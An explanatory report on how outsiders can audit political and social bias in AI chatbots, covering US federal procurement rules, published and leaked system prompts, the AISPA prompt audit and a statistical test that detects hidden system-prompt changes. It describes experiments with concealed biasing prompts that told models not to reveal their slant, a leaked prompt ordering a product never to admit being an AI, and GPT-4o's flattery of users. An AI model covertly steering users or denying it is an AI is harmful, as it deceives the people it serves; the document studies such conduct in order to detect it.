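NIST ran the weights of a newer model, DeepSeek V4, on cloud processors and set the temperature, top-p and system prompt as the developer recommended. It then reproduced one of DeepSeek's published benchmark scores to check that its set-up was not distorting the results. Outsiders cannot run the models behind ChatGPT or Claude this way.

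Even when a model's weights are open, outsiders can confuse the model's effects with those of the service around it. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek's online service wrote paragraphs about the treatment of the Uyghurs and then replaced them with a standard message, while versions run on people's own computers censored such subjects much less consistently. But the local versions were smaller models trained to imitate R1, because the full model is too large for a laptop. The online and local versions therefore differed in their weights as well as in the service, so comparing them can't show how much the service contributes.

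The final weights also do not show which part of training produced the stock statements. Researchers would need the base model for comparison, because fine-tuning is not a removable filter on top of a neutral model (Lin, 2026, *Six misconceptions about large language models*).

Some Chinese models are as closed as their American rivals. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested several on questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, using only cloud APIs. Qwen3 Max returned server errors for some sensitive prompts, which suggests a filter in front of the model. The study acknowledges that, for the answers it did receive, it may not fully separate the effects of the model's weights from those of the service.

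### Access that would allow a test

Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers need to be able to intervene at specific layers. At present, researchers can change only what the API exposes. The Princeton team could measure how ChatGPT's memory affected its election answers because users can turn memory off, but users can't turn off most other layers.

| Layer | What outsiders can do with a closed chatbot | What a test would need |
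|---|---|---|
| Weights | Choose the API model with the closest name | An exact version label on every answer, and old versions that stay available |
| System prompt | Add a circulated text that may be wrong | A way to run the product's real prompt, an earlier one or none |
| Sampler and reasoning | Vary the settings that the API allows | The chat product's own settings as an option |
| Routing between models | Compare accounts and look for differences | A record of which model answered, and a way to fix the choice |
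| Web search | Turn it off where the product permits | The retrieved pages, and a way to replace them |
| Filters and display | Read the finished answer | The model's answer before and after the filters |

Each switch would have to work in combination with the others. In the managers example, an auditor who could change the weights only under the old prompt would find 1 point and miss the other 5. Testing two layers with two settings each takes four runs, but testing all six in the table takes 64, so auditors would probably start with the layers that a company had just changed.

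Kirgis and colleagues also make a simpler request, for an API that behaves as much like the chat product as possible. It would let auditors measure the bias that users encounter, though not identify its source. ChatGPT, for example, can pass sensitive conversations to a different model, and researchers cannot currently test this at scale through the API. They can automate the website instead, but this is slow, and the companies' terms of service may forbid it. The Stanford team limited itself to 150 questions every three hours, so one run of its 1,458 prompts takes more than a day.

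A company could let auditors turn a layer on and off without showing them its contents. For example, they could run the same questions with and without the system prompt while its text stayed secret. The company has better reasons to withhold unfiltered answers about weapons or cyberattacks, but it could run the auditors' questions itself and return only the scores. The auditors would then have to trust that the company had tested the product that the public uses. To check, they could send some of the same questions from ordinary accounts and compare the results with the company's scores for the complete product, with every layer in its normal state. The two sets of results should be similar.

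## Disclosure rules and system-prompt audits

A large customer can demand documents that outside researchers never see. Since December 2025, US federal agencies have had to include terms on bias in nearly every new contract for a language model.

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against AI that is "woke", a mostly disparaging word for progressive ideas about race and gender. The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), covers only the models that federal agencies buy. On 11 December, the White House's Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to carry it out in a memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025).

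### What counts as bias

The order sets two conditions. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into the outputs unless the user's prompt calls for them or they are "readily accessible to the end user".

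Neither document specifies a reference or how large a difference from it would break the rule. The closest thing to a definition is the order's list of what DEI means in AI, which includes distorting facts about race or sex, discriminating on either ground, using concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, and "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". As one example, the order cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and Vikings, when users asked for pictures.

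A picture of a pope can be checked against history, but there is no such reference for an invented manager. Suppose a provider finds that 80% of the good managers its model invents are women. Under a literal reading of the rule, retraining the model to match the labour-force share would be a manipulation of sexual representation, and so would retraining it to produce an equal split. Leaving the 80% unchanged would probably be safe, because nobody intended it. The rule's text allows this reading, though agencies may never adopt it.

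The word "intentionally" also excludes many of the biases that researchers have traced to particular layers. For example, as far as anyone knows, OpenAI did not intend to make GPT-4o flatter people. The truth-seeking requirement is not limited to intentional bias, so a model that affirmed users' false beliefs could still break the rule.

### What vendors have to document

The memo has two levels of disclosure.

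| Level | What the vendor provides |
|---|---|
| Minimum, for every model | An acceptable use policy; model, system or data cards, which summarise training, risks and test scores; user guides; a way to report biased outputs |
| Enhanced, if the agency decides it needs more | Training steps that affect factual accuracy; system prompts; the kinds of output that filters block; bias tests and their methods; changes made to comply with foreign rules; changes made by a vendor that did not develop the model |
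| Protected where practicable | Model weights and other sensitive technical data |

The order lists the system prompt first among the documents a vendor can disclose to be open about ideological judgments. The memo makes it optional, so an agency that asks only for the minimum may never see it. A footnote suggests that models used by the public may need extra documents. Even then, the vendor gives the prompt to the agency, and the memo doesn't require either of them to publish it.

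The government often buys models through resellers or as part of a larger product. The memo acknowledges that these vendors can disclose only as much as the developer's cooperation allows. At the enhanced level, a reseller should disclose any filters, system prompts or fine-tuning it has added. These disclosures, which the agency must request, partly address the problem that each company in the chain knows only its own instructions.

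Under the order, agencies should make the disclosure terms a condition of payment and can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The vendor must then pay to remove the model.

Hickok (2026) argues in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that enforcement is the weaker part. Vendors can test their own models, and agencies must amend existing contracts before extending them, but sooner only "to the extent practicable". xAI signed an 18-month contract for Grok in September 2025, so that contract could run until about March 2027 without the new terms. A coalition that includes Hickok's organisation warned the budget office that buying Grok violates the order, but the administration kept expanding Grok's use.

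Hickok also objects that complaints about biased outputs go to the vendor, which has a conflict of interest. This is only partly right, because the memo also requires agencies to give their own staff a way to report violations. It mentions no such channel for members of the public who use an agency's chatbot.

### From guidance to contracts in 2026

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. That month the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, drafted a standard contract clause, and in June it published a heavily revised version. According to Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, the clause would impose duties on developers, operators, integrators and service providers, even those with no direct contract with the government. The clause would go further than the memo in reaching the companies behind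 a reseller.

The law firm Alston & Bird reports that the June draft of the GSA's AI contract clause barred contractors from intentionally embedding partisan judgments through training data, system prompts or other settings. It also let the government test models with undisclosed benchmarks. The draft exempted models built into common commercial products, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, which also lists protections for trade secrets.

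Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of the draft, including the bias principles. GSA issued the clause around the start of October as a "deviation", which let it change its contracts before completing formal rulemaking. Robles (2026) reports in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that the new language took effect on 19 October and included some changes that industry groups had requested.

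The budget office's memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to them where they can. In October the Pentagon sent its acquisition leaders guidance supporting the two principles, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). The memo lapses on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

### Who decides what is neutral

Critics can object that the order lets the government define neutrality, and much of the text supports them. It calls DEI one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies in AI and names no right-wing counterpart. An official could treat a model's explanation of research on unconscious bias in hiring as either a factual answer or forbidden dogma. Trump's words at the signing hardly suggested a neutral standard. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes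 him as saying Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models".

Only the order's ban on intentionally encoding ideological judgments supports the defense that it requires vendors to disclose their judgments, not adopt the government's. A vendor can comply with that ban by making the judgments accessible to users, and the order directs the budget office to accept system prompts, specifications or evaluations as disclosure. The general requirements of neutrality and truth-seeking have no such exception. A vendor that openly instructed its model to promote DEI would therefore meet the disclosure condition but could still lose the contract.

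The memo weakens both arguments. It repeats the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI", which makes the standard look more even-handed, although the order remains in force. It also makes the most relevant document optional, which weakens the defender's reply because that reply depends on disclosure.

Undisclosed benchmarks like those in the June draft would strengthen the objection. Keeping the questions secret stops vendors from training a model to pass the test, but it also means no one else can check what the government counts as neutral. The government could publish the scoring rules and a sample of old questions while keeping the current ones secret.

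### Which companies publish their prompts

*Who Controls the Conversation* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) reports a survey in which nearly 90% of users wanted more transparency about system prompts, according to a later paper that cites it.

In spring 2026, Anthropic was reportedly the only major AI lab still publishing the system prompts of its chat products, since xAI had apparently stopped updating the prompts it had published. OpenAI publishes a specification of how its models should behave, but this is a general policy, not ChatGPT's system prompt.

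A prompt can show how a company wants its model to discuss a sensitive subject. Willison quotes a passage, apparently from Claude's mid-2026 prompt, about Anthropic suspending two models that June to comply with US export controls. The instruction is for Claude to confirm the events "accurately and matter-of-factly" if someone asks. Readers can judge whether the instruction is fair, but they would have to question Claude to find out whether it works.

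Anthropic's published text covers only some chats and can't include the prompts of companies that build on Claude. Descriptions of tools such as web search can be very long. One circulating copy of the Claude Opus 4.6 prompt has about 102,000 characters, and another that includes the full tool descriptions has 237,000. A published prompt also omits the user's saved memories, the retrieved pages and the rules of separate filters.

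### Checking prompts line by line

A method called AISPA, short for Artificial Intelligence System Prompt Assurance, checks whether a prompt's instructions serve the user. To develop it, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AISPA*, collected the prompts of 88 commercial products from six public archives of leaked or published prompts. They looked at eight subjects:

- honesty about being an AI
- truthfulness
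- privacy
- safe use of tools
- the user's freedom from manipulation
- handling of unsafe requests
- prevention of harm
- fairness and neutrality

The auditors split each prompt into short passages, usually single sentences. They skipped passages that the product needed for its basic function and labeled the others protective (+1) or problematic (−1) on each relevant subject. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed the labels, six trained people checked them, and three experts made the final decisions. All three experts had to agree on a problematic label.

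The experts approved 2,346 protective labels and 74 problematic ones, covering 1,818 passages. The paper's abstract gives a different total of 3,249 instructions. All but one of the products had at least one protective instruction, but only 21 covered all eight subjects. At least one problematic instruction appeared in 34 products. One prompt included the instruction "NEVER say you are an AI language model or an assistant."

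Anthropic's products scored best, averaging 62.3 protective labels and 0.1 problematic ones. Claude proposed the labels for its own developer's prompts, although people reviewed them all. Counting labels also favours long prompts. Between 2024 and late 2025, the average number of protective labels rose from 15.0 to 38.4, while prompts grew from about 9,000 characters to over 30,000. Prompts therefore grew faster than the number of protective labels, which fell from roughly one per 600 characters to one per 800.

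AISPA's labels often don't settle whether an instruction is politically biased. The experts used a separate grey area for 29 passages, including instructions such as avoiding "woke" answers, that they considered risky but not clearly problematic. An agency applying the executive order could not use the labels to decide whether a prompt with such instructions is neutral.

The method also involves reading instructions without running the model. One of its examples of a protective instruction tells the model to adapt its tone to the user while staying "polite and neutral". The instruction to reflect a thread's tone, which xAI partly blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts, might look just as harmless to someone reading only the prompt.

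Leaked prompts may be out of date or incomplete. Lin and colleagues found no second copy of the prompt in another archive for 38 of the 88 products. They propose that companies confidentially submit their real prompts to independent auditors and receive a public certificate if they pass. That would solve the problem of authenticity, but an auditor would still need to test the product to learn how the instructions affect its output.

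### Detecting a change from the answers alone

Auditors who can't see the prompt can watch for changes in the answers. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) adapted a statistical test that other researchers had designed to detect copied system prompts. The test needs only a set of questions and repeated access to the chatbot.

The auditor first asks several open questions on a sensitive topic, such as the role of religious leaders in a crisis, and collects a number of answers to each. These are the baseline. Later the auditor asks the same questions again. A separate program converts every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The test averages the lists for each period and calculates how closely the two averages, m₁ and m₂, point in the same direction:

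s = (m₁ · m₂) / (|m₁| |m₂|)

When s is 1, the directions are the same. A chatbot's answers vary even when nothing has changed, so the auditor also needs to know how low s could fall by chance. For each question, the auditor mixes the old and new answers, splits them randomly into two groups and recalculates s, repeating this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value as low as the original value, the auditor reports a change.

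Kröger and Barkett simulated system-prompt changes by adding a bias to a neutral prompt. Some additions gave the model a religion. Others made it sympathetic to a conspiracy theory or political controversy, usually with an instruction not to say so openly, and the questions concerned politics in general. In the control cases, they left the prompt unchanged.

| Change | Model | Changes detected | False alarms |
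|---|---|---|---|
| Religious belief | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious belief | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious belief | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Conspiracy or controversy | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| Conspiracy or controversy | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Conspiracy or controversy | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Conservative Christian version of Grok's prompt | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

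The test can find changes that a reader might miss. In one example, a model with a neutral prompt listed points of agreement and dispute about abortion. With a hidden conservative Christian prompt, the same model argued for adoption and support for families without mentioning religion. A reader who saw only one of these answers could find it reasonable.

The 37 successes in the Grok result are weaker evidence than the number suggests, because they all concern a single edited prompt. The edit was also heavy, with repeated references to traditional values and faith, so the result doesn't show how well the test would detect one subtle sentence in a long prompt.

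A detected change isn't necessarily ideological. Spelling mistakes in a system prompt can trigger the test, and a harmless model update could too. The result doesn't reveal the direction of a change or the layer that caused it. If the bias was already present when the auditor collected the baseline, the test doesn't detect it.

An auditor who checked ten topics every week would run 520 tests a year and could expect about 26 false alarms at the 5% threshold. Weekly checks could also miss an edit that lasts less than a day, such as the one behind Grok's remarks about South Africa. A practical monitor would need frequent checks, a stricter threshold, and people to read the answers after each alarm.

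### Auditing the layers in between

Most audits examine either the model or the finished product. *Caught in the Cascade*, a 2025 position paper by Neumann and Singh, argues that both approaches miss the "middle layers", such as memory, system prompts, knowledge bases and safety filters.

In one example, a user tells a mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." The chatbot's memory retrieves earlier messages about deadlines and working late. Following its guidelines, the chatbot then treats the problem as work-related, and a safety filter combines these signals and escalates the case as possible burnout. Testing the model would show that it recognises distress, and testing the product would show the final response, but neither test would show how the memory, guidelines and filter together turned one sentence into a high-priority case.

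In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) extend the argument to the companies that control each component. They want auditors to track how information changes as it passes between components and to test different combinations of settings. In the chatbot example, an auditor would record the user's message, the retrieved memories, the text sent to the model, and the answer before and after filtering. The auditor could then repeat the conversation without the memories to see whether they caused the escalation.

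The record alone wouldn't prove this, because the filter might have reacted to the word "overwhelmed" anyway. The Stanford team failed to reproduce chat products by adding circulated system prompts to the API, which supports looking beyond a single component.

Neither paper includes an experiment, a standard procedure or an estimate of the cost. A full audit would need every company in the chain to cooperate, and some would have good reasons to refuse. Neumann and Singh acknowledge that revealing safety instructions can help attackers, and suggest selective disclosure.

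| Measure | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| US guidance, minimum level | Training, in summary | Usually the system prompt, memory and retrieved pages |
| US guidance, enhanced level | Fine-tuning, system prompts and filters, as the vendor describes them | Memory, retrieved pages and independent evidence of each layer's effect |
| Published prompts | The provider's own instructions, for some chats | Operators' prompts and all other layers |
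| AISPA | The wording of system prompts | The effect of that wording, and all other layers |
| *Don't Change My View* | A change in the combined output of all layers | The layer responsible, and any bias already in the baseline |
| Middle-layer audits | In principle, each step between user and model | The origin of a bias within training |

The US guidance doesn't list any document that covers the sampler, and AISPA doesn't examine the sampler either. A vendor could hand over every document at the enhanced level without mentioning a sampler like LLaDA's, which tilted the model's stories towards men.
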